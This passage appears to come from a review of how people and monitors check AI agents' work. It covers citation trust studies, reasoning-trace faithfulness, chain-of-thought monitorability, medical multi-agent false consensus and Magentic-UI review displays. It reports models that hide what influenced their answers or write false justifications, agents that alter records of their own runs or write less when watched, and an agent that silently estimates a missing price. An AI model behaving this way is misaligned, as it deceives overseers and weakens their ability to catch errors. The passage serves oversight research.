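Zhan and colleagues also had two people audit 20 runs by hand. Both had master's degrees in computer science and fact-checking experience. A run contained about 441 units (155 actions and 286 claims), for a total of about 8,800. At 10 to 20 seconds per unit, one pass took 25 to 50 person-hours. The annotators agreed well before discussing their differences (kappa = 0.83).

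Dividing by 20 gives 1.25 to 2.5 hours per run for one annotator, or 2.5 to 5 person-hours for both. They repeated the procedure three times. An agent can produce the report in minutes, so checking every step takes far longer than the run.

The annotators checked whether the software had copied the run accurately, split it correctly, judged the actions and restrictions properly and traced errors to the right origin. None of these checks required comparing every claim with its source, so even this was not a full source-by-source audit. The team tested the software's ability to check claims against sources separately, on two public fact-checking datasets, where it was 95.2% and 87.3% accurate. A person who also did this check would need more time, because opening and reading a document usually takes longer than 20 seconds.

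The audit was meant to test the software, not the agents. In the first round, the annotators found discrepancies in 71% of the units they reviewed, most of them serious. The team rewrote the software's instructions after each round, and the figure fell to about 46% and then 4%. The 4% may be too low, because the team tested the software on the same 20 runs they had used to improve it. Automated checking could save reviewers a lot of time, but this software was unreliable until people had spent many hours correcting it.

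At the annotators' pace, a coordinator with 15 minutes could check 45 to 90 of the 441 units, so she would have to choose which ones to check. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that research agents should link every key claim to specific evidence, instead of just keeping a log of their actions. With such links, she could go from the claim about oxygen to the paragraph it is based on without reading the rest of the run.

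### Whether people open the sources

People rarely follow links to cited sources in ordinary use. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed browsing by 900 US adults in March 2025. On pages where Google displayed an AI summary, they clicked a cited source in about 1% of visits.

Many of those searches were presumably casual, but people also check little when accuracy matters. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chat systems. The click rate on references was at most about 12% for every system, and satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5. In the *GhostCite* (2026) survey, 23 of 30 peer reviewers said they did not check references thoroughly, and 24 said they had never suspected a fake one.

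Two experiments varied whether citations were valid. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 US adults AI search answers, some with reference links and some without. Links increased trust, and invented or broken links increased it as much as valid ones. People who saw links also clicked more and spent longer on the results, but this did not make invalid links less persuasive on average.

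Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, let 303 people ask a chatbot their own questions. The answers came with no citations, one or five, and some participants saw citations taken at random from other people's questions. Citations raised trust by about 0.39 points on a ten-point scale, but making them random removed 0.27 points of that gain, leaving about a third. Participants checked the citations on only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%), where checking meant moving the mouse over the citation number to see the web address. People who checked random citations trusted the answer about as much as people who saw no citations, but discovering an irrelevant source did not reduce their trust in later answers.

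*When Should I Trust This?* (2026) summarises an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people who verified the sources were better at deciding when to rely on an AI answer, although they still sometimes relied on incorrect answers.

The most encouraging result comes from a design that shows the evidence beside the claim. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, Law, Li and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot that analyses website visits. If it reports that 31.3% of users abandoned their shopping carts, a reader can hover over the number to see the calculation: 67.3% of South African mobile users added an item and 36% reached the checkout, a difference of 31.3%. In two experiments with 90 participants each, people who saw these citations rated correct claims as more accurate, and incorrect claims as less accurate, than people who saw no explanation. They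 also rated incorrect claims as less accurate than people who saw program code.

So citations can help people tell good claims from bad ones, and don't always simply increase trust. The difference may be that Law and colleagues gave readers a few plain steps to check, while readers given a web link have to find the relevant passage in a long document. Their participants were also specifically asked to assess claims. Researchers have since tried a citation-style display on a web agent, but a short calculation is much easier to display than the reason for choosing one evacuation guideline over another.

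### Humanitarian situation reports

Aid agencies use situation reports to summarise what has happened in a crisis and what people need. In *A Large-Language-Model Framework for Automated Humanitarian Situation Reporting*, Decostanzi, Mejova and Kalimeri (2025) built a system that writes these reports and tested it on 1,117 documents about 13 events, including floods in Afghanistan and the conflict in Sudan. The system groups passages by topic, writes questions about each topic, answers them with citations and summarises the answers. Each citation shows the original paragraph, the document's title and a link, so an analyst can check whether the paragraph supports the answer without searching through the document.

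The design helps less with dependence. After the model writes an answer, a separate step reassigns its citations by scoring how well each retrieved document matches the cited claim. Shared keywords make up 80% of the score, and the document's similarity to the original question makes up the rest. This may correct some bad citations, but it selects the document that best matches the answer, which may not be the one the model used. Khan and Bhuyan's cartoon example also shows how shared words can make this kind of matching choose the wrong document.

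Annotators checked 1,146 citations and found that 76.3% fully supported the claim, 5.9% partly supported it, and the remaining 17.8% gave no support. Five experts, four from UNICEF and one from the humanitarian data organisation Data Friendly Space, then compared the system's reports with those of two other systems, without knowing which system had written each report. They valued the executive summary, the choice of several ways to organise the report, and the transparent citations. They also rated the system highly for analytical depth, but rated none of the three systems particularly highly for reliability.

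SmartBook, one of the other systems in the comparison, discards topics with only two documents and therefore left out a substantial part of the collection. The experts rated it well for ease of use, which Decostanzi and colleagues attribute to its shorter, simpler reports, so missing sources can make a report more pleasant to read.

The experts had given feedback during the system's design, so they were not fully independent judges. The evaluation used past events and did not test whether the reports led to better decisions during a live crisis. It also did not measure which important documents the reports missed. The experts' praise for transparent citations shows that they want them, but not that they use them to find errors, because the evaluation did not measure whether they opened the citations, how many of the faulty ones they caught or how long checking took.

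Checking every citation in a full report on the Afghan floods would take roughly two hours, assuming 20 seconds per citation. The flood documents formed seven topics, and the system writes up to six questions per topic, giving at most 42 answers. The annotated answers averaged almost nine citations each, so a full report could contain about 370. An analyst preparing a weekly report probably has time to check them all, but a coordinator with an hour to evacuate a care home does not.

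## Reasoning traces: what a reader can learn from a model's stated reasoning

An analyst who can't open 370 citations might read the model's reasoning trace instead. The trace uses ordinary sentences, takes minutes to read and appears to explain the model's choice directly. It may not, depending on how the model produced it and how readers interpret it.

### How a model writes a trace

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on all the text before it. A reasoning model writes a long reasoning trace before its answer, so the answer depends partly on the trace. The trace serves as scratch paper. Once a model has written that a route is 14 kilometres long, it can use the figure later without calculating it again.

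A reasoning trace doesn't show the large calculation inside the network that produces each token. Developers also train reasoning models largely on whether the final answer is right, which rewards reasoning that helps the model, even if a person can't follow it. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) compared several kinds of trace as training material. Traces from the model DeepSeek R1 improved accuracy the most, but people rated them the least comprehensible and the most mentally demanding. People found correct traces generated by an algorithm the easiest to understand, and those improved accuracy the least.

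A model's reasoning trace affects its answer. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted short passages into the reasoning of three models, which processed the passages as if they had written them. The inserted hints reliably changed the answers across 45,000 samples. When asked directly about this influence, the models systematically concealed it.

This partly helps auditors. If the flood coordinator could correct a line of the trace, such as the height of the bus, before the model answered, the route would probably change too. Asking the model afterwards what influenced its choice is a much weaker check.

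### The hint experiment

To measure faithfulness, a researcher has to know something that influenced the answer. The usual method is to plant it:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint added, such as a remark that an expert prefers option C.
3. Keep the cases in which the answer changed to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the trace in each of those cases mentions the hint.

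The score is the share of traces kept in step 3 that mention the hint. If hints change 200 answers and 50 of the traces mention them, the score is 25%. Models sometimes change their answers by chance, so careful testers also have to estimate how many answers would have changed without a hint.

*Reasoning for No Reason* describes the best-known version, which Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran in April 2025 using hints that pointed to wrong answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used it, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, according to the Brazilian news article *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (Exame, 2026). In a further experiment, the team rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models often wrote false justifications for these answers instead of mentioning the hints. A false justification is worse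 for an auditor than an omission, because a convincing one gives her a reason to stop checking.

Those models are now several generations old, and researchers have since questioned the score itself. In a paper at the ACL conference in July 2026, Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed that a hint can influence the written steps without being mentioned in them. For example, a remark about option C might prompt a model to look for arguments for C, find a good one and choose C because of it. The hint experiment would count that trace as unfaithful, although the argument contributed to the answer. Exame reports that, for some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed under other measures of faithfulness.

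The 25% figure is therefore too pessimistic as a general estimate of how much of a trace to believe. But the omission still matters to a reviewer. If the prompt mentions the driver's usual route and the model argues only for that route, the reviewer would want to know why it didn't consider the others.

### Hard tasks and the monitorability debate

A trace can omit some causes of a model's output and still help someone catch a problem. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by Korbak, Balesni and many co-authors, describes this use of traces in its subtitle as a "new and fragile opportunity".

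The case for reading traces depends on the task being hard. When a task needs more steps than a model can carry out internally, the model has to write down intermediate results, which a reader can see. Following a hint in a multiple-choice question takes almost no work, so the hint experiment tests traces on a task where the model hardly needs one. On this view, it is much harder for a model to omit a dangerous plan that requires long calculation from its trace than to omit a mention of the hint.

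Exame describes tests presented at the ICML conference in which reading a model's reasoning exposed problems that a monitor missed when it saw only actions. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's December findings, OpenAI has reported that its agents sometimes tried to alter records of their own runs, but that their reasoning remained transparent when they did. The article adds that METR, which evaluates AI models, found no evidence that models had successfully tampered with their reasoning.

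Models keep getting better at reasoning without writing, which weakens the argument. AISI tested models on mathematics problems that they had to solve with no written working. Previously tested models could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 6 minutes, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take about 40 minutes. A person needs far less than 40 minutes to name the hazard in a photograph or choose between three roads. Route planning differs from mathematics, but a current model could probably make many of the judgements in an emergency pipeline without writing any reasoning, and the traces for those judgements would then be the least dependable.

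AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on 2 December 2026, reported that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. AISI had predicted the decline in May in *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann et al.), which drew on 25 expert interviews.

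AISI also found that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. The test did not measure how often models omit things without being told to. In a simulated security test, a monitor that saw only actions caught a smaller share of successful violations by recent models, but it still caught nearly all of those that required the most complex actions. 凤凰网 reports that Google DeepMind and OpenAI have both acknowledged a decline in their latest models.

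In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI studied monitorability indirectly, by measuring how well a model reasons without writing and how well it can control what it writes. Better pretraining and some architecture changes improved unwritten reasoning. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, and training on text from other models could both increase a model's control over what it writes. The team calls the measures imperfect but expects models to become harder to monitor as they scale. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that Pachocki's 2025 position paper had asked developers to report changes of this kind.

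Traces also change when a model suspects it is being watched. In 96% of runs in one AISI test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after learning that a monitor was present. It also found that six models wrote about possibly being tested in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one evaluation, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of the real coding sessions it examined. A hospital or emergency service that judges a system by its traces in a trial may therefore see different traces once the system is in use.

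A reviewer can even miss more violations when it sees the reasoning trace. In another AISI simulation, GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. It missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI hasn't published the number of records or an explanation. Related models may share blind spots, and AISI had little chance to rule this out because OpenAI had temporarily asked it to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models. An innocent explanation may also make a bad action look acceptable. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) describes research that also suggests this, with the greatest danger where the reasoning is the main clue. If people react similarly, they should look at what the agent did before reading its reasoning.

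AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly when misbehaviour is hard to hide or needs long reasoning. It sees no sign that the trends will reverse on their own.

### What people take from a trace

Most of the monitors in that debate are other models. A person who reads a trace also faces the problem that its sentences may not connect in the way they appear to.

In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether readers could tell which earlier sentence influenced a later one. The researchers deleted one sentence at a time from a trace and had the model rewrite the later sentence with randomness turned off. If its meaning changed, the deleted sentence had influenced it. They then gave 80 graduates 50 questions, each with four candidate sentences, only one of which was influential. Participants even saw how the later sentence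 would begin without the influential one.

Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, against 25% for guessing. The best participant scored 48%. Neither a technical education nor experience with AI helped, and participants who took longer did no better, although the average was 52 seconds per question. On the 25 questions where at least half of the participants agreed, the most popular choice was right only about 40% of the time. Participants did better with DeepSeek R1 (38%) than with Qwen-3 (21%, below chance).

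One question shows why the task is so hard. A man runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the later sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The right answer was the filler sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," although the obvious choice is the sentence that restates the problem, including the 60 metres. The model began differently without the filler sentence, but it could still find the distance in the original question if the restatement was removed.

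The experiment measured which sentence triggered the next one, and that is not quite the same as measuring which fact the answer depended on. It also used easy arithmetic that the models always got right, so there were no wrong answers to explain. The result undermines audits in which a reader follows the argument backwards to find where a run went wrong. Changing an input and rerunning the stage is a safer way to find that. The experiment doesn't show that people can't spot a false statement in a trace.

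*Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) examined how reasoning traces affect readers' own judgement. In the experiment, 559 people answered ten logic questions in the style of the US law school admission test, with help from an AI model. One group saw only the model's answer. A second saw the answer with a summary of the model's reasoning. A third saw the full trace first and had to press a button to reveal the answer. The models averaged five correct answers out of ten, so accepting every answer was a poor strategy.

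The researchers had predicted that both summarized and full reasoning traces would improve scores, but neither did. People who saw summaries scored about the same as those who saw only answers, but they trusted the model more and found it more pleasant to use. This fits a wider tendency to trust a process that looks reasonable. People who saw full traces scored lower. Every group substantially overestimated its score, the full-trace group most of all. The overestimation was linked to how much people enjoyed the interaction, not to how much they trusted the model.

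The result for summaries is more reliable, because the summary group and the answer-only group both used GPT-5. GPT-5 doesn't reveal its full reasoning, so the full traces came from a smaller open model, gpt-oss-20b. The team chose questions on which the two models performed equally well, but the models' writing may differ in ways other than length, and only one group had to press a button. Fernandes and colleagues recommend that people reason for themselves before they see the model's trace or answer. A coordinator could sketch a route first, if she has time, though the experiment didn't test whether this works.

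Traces from working agents are no easier to read. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 people at a large technology company who use agents daily. Ten said they often watched the agent work to catch mistakes, which the developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues rarely did. One stopped a run after noticing the agent was looking in the wrong folder. But participants mostly described the traces as illegible, and one without a technical background said, "I basically trust it."

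Pu and colleagues built a side panel that extracts decisions the agent has made without asking. In a test with 16 people, it helped them notice things they had not specified, but it also increased their mental workload. For the care home, such a panel might list "assumed an ordinary bus" or "assumed departure at noon". A coordinator can check either assumption in seconds without reconstructing the argument around it.

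### When medical agents agree

Some systems produce several traces for the same case. Medical multi-agent systems give language models roles such as radiologist or cardiologist, let them discuss a patient, and combine their views into one answer. A doctor who reads the discussion may see three specialists agreeing and take that as confirmation.

How much the agreement is worth depends on independence. Suppose each of three agents is right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question. If they judge independently and all agree, the probability that they are right is

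0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.2³) = 0.512 / 0.520 ≈ 0.98

If two of them just repeat the first, the probability stays at 0.80. The doctor sees three matching opinions in both cases.

Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, found that agents' discussions in real systems are often close to repetition. They identified ten recurring failures in logs of these discussions, then ran an automated auditor alongside six systems on 14,400 test runs covering written questions and medical images.

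| Failure | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Agents repeat their initial views instead of re-examining the evidence | 98.4% |
| An agent fails to use the specialist knowledge its role calls for | 42.7% |
| The final answer gives weight to a role's authority instead of the evidence | 28.8% |
| An agent reports a fact or visual detail that the case doesn't support | 16.6% |
| The final answer neglects contradictions between the agents' reasons | 5.5% |
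| An incorrect majority suppresses a correct minority view | 5.1% |

In one case, an agent looking at a pathology image mistook the specimen label for a surgical clamp. It initially chose the right answer, but the discussion then amplified the misreading. Deference to authority also became more common as discussions went on, from 35% at the first attempt to combine the views to 69% at the third. Part of that rise may reflect selection, if the cases that needed a third attempt were harder to begin with.

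These percentages are rough. Medical experts checked 400 of the auditor's judgements, half of them alarms. They found six missed failures and 48 false alarms, so about one alarm in four was wrong. The experts also sometimes disagreed (Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement for more than two raters, was 0.63). An error of that size matters far more for the failures found in 5% of cases than for one found in 98%.

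More discussion didn't reliably produce better answers. Some combinations of system and model beat a single model, but many did worse, particularly where the single model was already strong. Zhu and colleagues advise clinicians to treat a unanimous recommendation as a preliminary hypothesis. A reviewer with little time would probably learn more from the opinions the agents gave before they saw each other's, and from the reasons behind each vote. Two agents can choose the same diagnosis for reasons that can't both be true, and a summary of only the consensus won't show this. Even the initial opinions won't be fully independent if the same underlying model is used for every role.

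### Suspicious traces and clean traces

Suppose that an irrelevant remark in the prompt determines a model's answer in 20% of runs. In those runs, the model mentions relying on the remark in its trace 25% of the time, as in the Claude result. In the other runs, it writes a similar-sounding line 5% of the time, because models also write about options they later reject. The 20% and 5% figures are illustrative.

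A reader who finds such a line should raise her estimate of the probability of a fault from 20% to about 56% (0.05 out of 0.09). One who finds nothing should lower hers only to about 16% (0.15 out of 0.91). A suspicious trace is therefore a good reason to stop and check, though it doesn't prove there is a fault, and a clean trace is very weak evidence that there isn't one. A clean trace is stronger evidence when the task forces the model to write down the relevant step. If the trace mentioned the real cause 90% of the time, a clean one would lower the probability to less than 3%. The monitorability debate is largely about which tasks still force the model to write such steps down.

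A trace can also describe its evidence accurately and still end in the wrong answer. *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning*, by Zhao, Liu and colleagues, describes a model that had to calculate the number of ways to choose 82 items from 85. Its calculator correctly returned 98,770 and confirmed that choosing 3 items from 85 gives the same number. The model had favoured the right option, which included both expressions, before using the calculator, but then switched to one that listed only the number.

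The team had GPT-5 label the evidence in traces where the model used a tool and then gave a wrong answer. The evidence appeared to support the wrong answer in 36.6% of these traces. In about 61%, it contradicted the answer or was irrelevant to it, so a reader who compared the two might have noticed the mismatch. The model's confidence would not have helped, because in 98% of the traces with contradictory or irrelevant evidence, the model still gave its wrong answer a probability of at least 80%. When people examined 240 of the wrong traces, the most common problem, at 35%, was that a tool had returned evidence against the answer and the model had taken it in but still given that answer.

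The best place for a reader with little time to start is therefore the end of the trace, where they can compare the last piece of evidence with the final answer. The flood coordinator would have found no mismatch, because the map showed the underpass as dry and the route went through it. But the trace might have named the underpass, and then she would have known where to look on the photograph.

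## Reviewing a web agent's steps: three studies of Magentic-UI

Magentic-UI, an open-source research prototype from Microsoft, is an agent that browses the web, runs code and edits files. It shows the text and pictures from a run on one screen, so a reviewer who spots a problem in the text can look for the matching picture there. Researchers have used it to test whether people who can look at every step notice when one goes wrong.

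### What the user sees and can change

In *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025), a run starts with a plan, written as a list of plain-English steps. The user can edit the list or ask for changes in a message, and the agent does not start until she accepts the plan. The screen then splits in two, with the execution trace in one half as text. The trace has a heading for each step of the plan, with the agent's actions underneath, and the interface collapses these actions when the agent finishes the step. The other half shows the live browser and keeps a series of screenshots, and an icon beside an action opens the matching screenshot. The run ends with a written answer and any files the agent produced.

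The user can pause the run at any time and take over the browser, for example to pick a different seat on a shuttle bus, then hand it back. The agent can also ask her for help, though its instructions discourage this until its own attempts have failed. It needs her approval for actions it can't undo, such as a payment. Afterwards she can read through the actions or ask follow-up questions. Magentic-UI therefore lets her check the work at all four moments in the flood example, from the plan to the finished result.

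### The price of a youth ticket

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 12 participants each. All worked for a large technology company and had used AI agents before, so they were probably better prepared than most users.

In the first study, each participant ran three tasks at the same time. The counts below exclude attempts that timed out or hit technical faults.

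| Task | Wrong final results | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza to an online cart | 1 of 9 | The log listed three items as added, but the cart held two |
| List every tuna appetiser on a recipe site | 5 of 10 | The agent usually didn't scroll down to the appetiser section |
| Work out the saving from annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 | The agent most often estimated a price it couldn't find |

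These results reflect the agent and participant working together. Participants could edit the plan, take over the browser and try again, so every error in the table is one that neither the agent nor a person corrected.

In the aquarium task, the agent had to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes for the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. The family had two adults and children aged 5 and 2, and planned four visits in a year. The agent needed to find both sets of prices, multiply the daily total by four and subtract the cost of the passes. In six of the 12 attempts it couldn't find the youth price, so it estimated one and carried on. The older child's ticket counts four times, so an estimate $5 too high would add $20 to the apparent saving, and the answer would still look plausible.

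Three of the six participants affected noticed the estimate. None of the three went on to find the correct answer.

The agent had made other choices for the family. Ticket prices differed from day to day, and of the three participants who noticed this, one wanted the average price, one the highest price and one the weekend price. The aquarium also charged Washington residents a different price, and the agent assumed that the family lived elsewhere. Only two participants noticed this assumption, one because Magentic-UI had prompted them and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues accepted the agent's default choices as correct unless a participant had specified something else, so these disagreements don't explain the ten wrong results.

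The agent's assumption about residency seems to have depended on the website's layout rather than on anything about the family. It consistently assumed non-residency on the aquarium's site, where visitors must tick a box to claim residency, and residency on the Seattle Children's Museum's site, which lists all its prices on one page.

The formula for reviewing stages at the start assumed that a reviewer repairs every error she notices. For the youth price, reviewers caught 3 of the 6 errors and repaired none. A reviewer who doubts a value also needs a way to find the right one. To check a doubtful flood map, she might look at a second photograph or phone someone near the underpass.

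Most participants found the trace long-winded and repetitive. Many looked mainly at the final result, or opened the details only when something in the result seemed odd. A plausible saving would not prompt them to open the details. One participant said "I'm just gonna trust it" after noticing that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website.

### Three shorter displays

The obvious remedy for a long trace is a summary, and the second study compared three kinds. The researchers prepared them by hand:

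- The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined in order.
- The citation display explained the answer in a short text, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots.
- The specification listed what had to be true for the answer to be right, with a tick beside each requirement the agent had met, and then the assumptions it had made, such as a museum membership without guest passes.

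All three opened screenshots with the relevant passages highlighted, and participants could still consult the full trace. Eight of the 12 had taken part in the first study. The participants imagined returning to a finished task and judged whether the agent's answer was correct.

| Display | Right when the agent was wrong | Right when the agent was correct | Average review time |
|---|---|---|---|
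| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The ranking in the first column is uncertain because the percentages correspond to only 9, 12 and 15 right judgements out of 23. Each display also had its own tasks, two with wrong answers and one with a correct answer. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues caution that the study was not balanced by task, so the tasks shown with the specification may have had errors that were easier to find. The times also suggest that the tasks mattered. Participants using citations took 294 seconds on average over wrong answers and 574 over the correct one, while those using the flowchart took longer over the wrong ones.

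Reviewing one answer therefore took between six and a half and nine minutes. That includes time spent thinking aloud and typing a justification, which a coordinator would skip. However, the questions were about ticket prices and hiking trails, and participants were not dealing with an emergency.

Of the three summaries, participants liked the specification best on average and the flowchart least. They liked the full interface even less, but ranked it highest for checking an answer. Another study, *XAgen* (Wang, Koh and colleagues, 2025), gave eight people a tool for finding faults in teams of agents, and their favourite feature was its flowchart of the logs. The study collected ratings but didn't count the errors people found, and a flowchart can make a run easier to follow without making its mistakes easier to see.

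### How a reasonable process hides a wrong answer

When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often gave the agent's process as their reason. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable."

The agent's process was usually reasonable. For the aquarium task, a sensible process is to open the website, find the ticket and pass prices, multiply and subtract. That description fits equally well whether the agent used the real youth price or invented one, because the mistake lies in how it carried out a single step. A summary of the run leaves out the detail that would expose the mistake. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed took a similar risk when they judged finished work by its plan.

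Visible evidence can reassure people in the same way. One participant accepted a wrong answer because the display showed the information she would have relied on herself. In the third study, participants often checked the arithmetic, or whether the screenshots matched the text, and missed an error elsewhere. Those checks were easy, and when an answer passed them, participants probably felt they had verified all of it.

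People also use the process to find errors, so hiding it doesn't solve the problem. One participant caught a wrong answer by noticing that the agent had never read the reviews to see whether the reviewer had a child. People struggled to place the facts they were checking when they couldn't see the order of events. One said of the specification that the "context is very torn apart". Participants went back to the full trace eight times when using the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with citations, which may partly explain why the specification took longest.

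### Faster, more confident and about as accurate

For the third study, the researchers built a display that kept the full trace and put the specification beneath it. Each requirement had a green tick if it was met, a yellow question mark if that was unknown, or a red cross if it was contradicted. Clicking on a requirement or an assumption scrolled to the sentence and screenshot behind it. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with a version of the original display and four with the new one. Half the answers were wrong, and participants had about five minutes to judge each answer.

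Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the differences as Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of individual results and corrects for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Measure | Original display | New display | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
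| Time taken when participants caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | about −1.5 to 0.1 |
| Confidence when they missed an error, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

For errors that participants caught, a g of −0.65 means the average time fell by about two-thirds of the typical spread. If the times follow a bell curve, roughly three-quarters of these reviews with the new display were faster than the average one with the old display. Over all answers, the average time fell by only 12 seconds, from 233 to 221. The accuracy figure of 0.18 amounts to 37 correct judgements out of 48 instead of 35. Among people who missed an error, the confidence figure of 0.85 means that about four in five using the new display were surer of themselves than the average person using the old one, again assuming a bell curve.

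With 12 participants, these estimates are imprecise. The interval for speed includes zero, so the new display may not have saved any time. The interval for accuracy runs from a moderate loss to a large gain, so a useful improvement is still possible. The interval for confidence barely excludes zero. The calculations for speed and confidence treat each judgement as independent, although several came from the same person, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

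The accuracy results are more discouraging. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. They made two more correct judgements with the new display because they rejected no correct answers, compared with two with the original. The catch rate stayed at 0.54, a little below the 0.6 assumed for the flood pipeline, while the false alarm rate fell.

Confidence also became less informative. With the original display, people who accepted a wrong answer rated their confidence at 3.6 on average, and people who accepted a correct one at 5.0. A manager could have found some of the errors by sending low-confidence approvals to a second reviewer. With the new display, the averages were 4.8 and 4.7, so low confidence no longer indicated a mistake. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people supervising coding agents, distinguishes perceived oversight,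 meaning how carefully and successfully people think they checked, from effective oversight, meaning whether they found and dealt with a planted defect. The new Magentic-UI display seems to have increased only perceived oversight.

The green ticks may be partly to blame. The researchers based them on the agent's own account, so the display showed a tick even if the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met. A specification for the care-home route would have a tick beside "avoids flooded roads", because the route avoids every road that the map marks as flooded. The list of assumptions would be more useful if it included "roads with no marked water are dry".

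In *HANSEL*, a separate team (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) found a similar pattern with a different design. Their tool reopens the web pages an agent relied on, with the agent's searches and filters still in place, so that a user can correct a wrong setting directly. In one task, the agent had looked for the cheapest student apartment in Highland Park instead of Detroit. Fourteen people used both this tool and an ordinary display with source links and a list of the agent's steps. When they reached the right answer, they took 130 seconds on average with the tool and 168 without it. Their confidence was 6.1 out of 7 with the tool and 4.8 without it. When the agent was wrong, they reached the right answer 19 times out of 28 (68%) with the tool and 17 times out of 28 (61%) without it. The difference in overall accuracy was not statistically significant.

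*From Watching to Steering* (2026) is more encouraging. It reports that 20 users of coding agents found errors faster and more accurately with a redesigned display than with the agent's ordinary logs. Participants worked from portions of recorded sessions, so they may have had less to search through than in a complete run.

None of the Magentic-UI studies had a group that saw only the final answer. They compare ways of showing the steps, so they can't show how much seeing the steps helps, and the case for auditing them depends on that. Participants in the third study could also use the web freely, and many redid the task themselves, so the two displays may have helped little in catching some of the 13 errors they found. The agents ran on GPT-4o in the second study and GPT-5 in the third. A current agent would make fewer of these mistakes, but it is unknown whether people would be any better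 at catching the ones that remain.

### Choosing the steps worth checking

Zhang and colleagues labelled 96 runs by web agents and found that a run had about 12 steps, of which only three were needed to verify the result. The others included loading pages, scrolling and failed attempts. Software that picked out the right three would save the reviewer a lot of reading, but she would depend on its selection. The tool Zhang and colleagues built found 86% of the pages that mattered.

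Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, use a second AI model as a monitor. It looks for decisions the user would want to know about and links each one to evidence. Before the monitor reads a run, a program that uses no language model sorts the record into activities, grouping the user's request with the agent's actions and reply. Every item keeps a reference to its place in the original record.

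One of their tests used 100 real coding sessions in which a user had later objected to something the agent did, such as deleting saved data during a clean-up. The researchers cut off each record just before the objection and asked the monitor which decision the user should check. The two best of the eight models cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 61 sessions when given sorted records, compared with 55 when given unsorted ones. For three of the models, the average success rate with unsorted records fell from 67% in the shortest third of sessions to 42% in the longest third. Sorting raised the rate for the longest third by about 11 percentage points.

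A monitor that raises too many alerts would bring back approval fatigue. In a further test, half of the coding sessions contained a decision worth raising. GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 94% of those sessions and 84% of the others, while GLM-5.3 flagged 54% and 16%. If one session in ten contained such a decision, only about one in nine of Luna's alerts would be justified, and about one in four of GLM's. GLM would also miss almost half of the decisions.

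Sun and colleagues also connected their method to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for five research tasks adapted from real problems. In one, Codex had to choose the best version of a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories. Without the review step, Codex selected a version that scored 90 out of 120, against 86 for the original, and reported an improvement of 3.3 percentage points. With the review step, it traced that version's 80 extra training examples and found that 8 came from the data used for scoring, so it kept the original. A person could verify that finding by comparing a few records. Codex ran each task only once with the review and once without, and nobody measured how well human reviewers did with the evidence.

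### Findings that a person can look up

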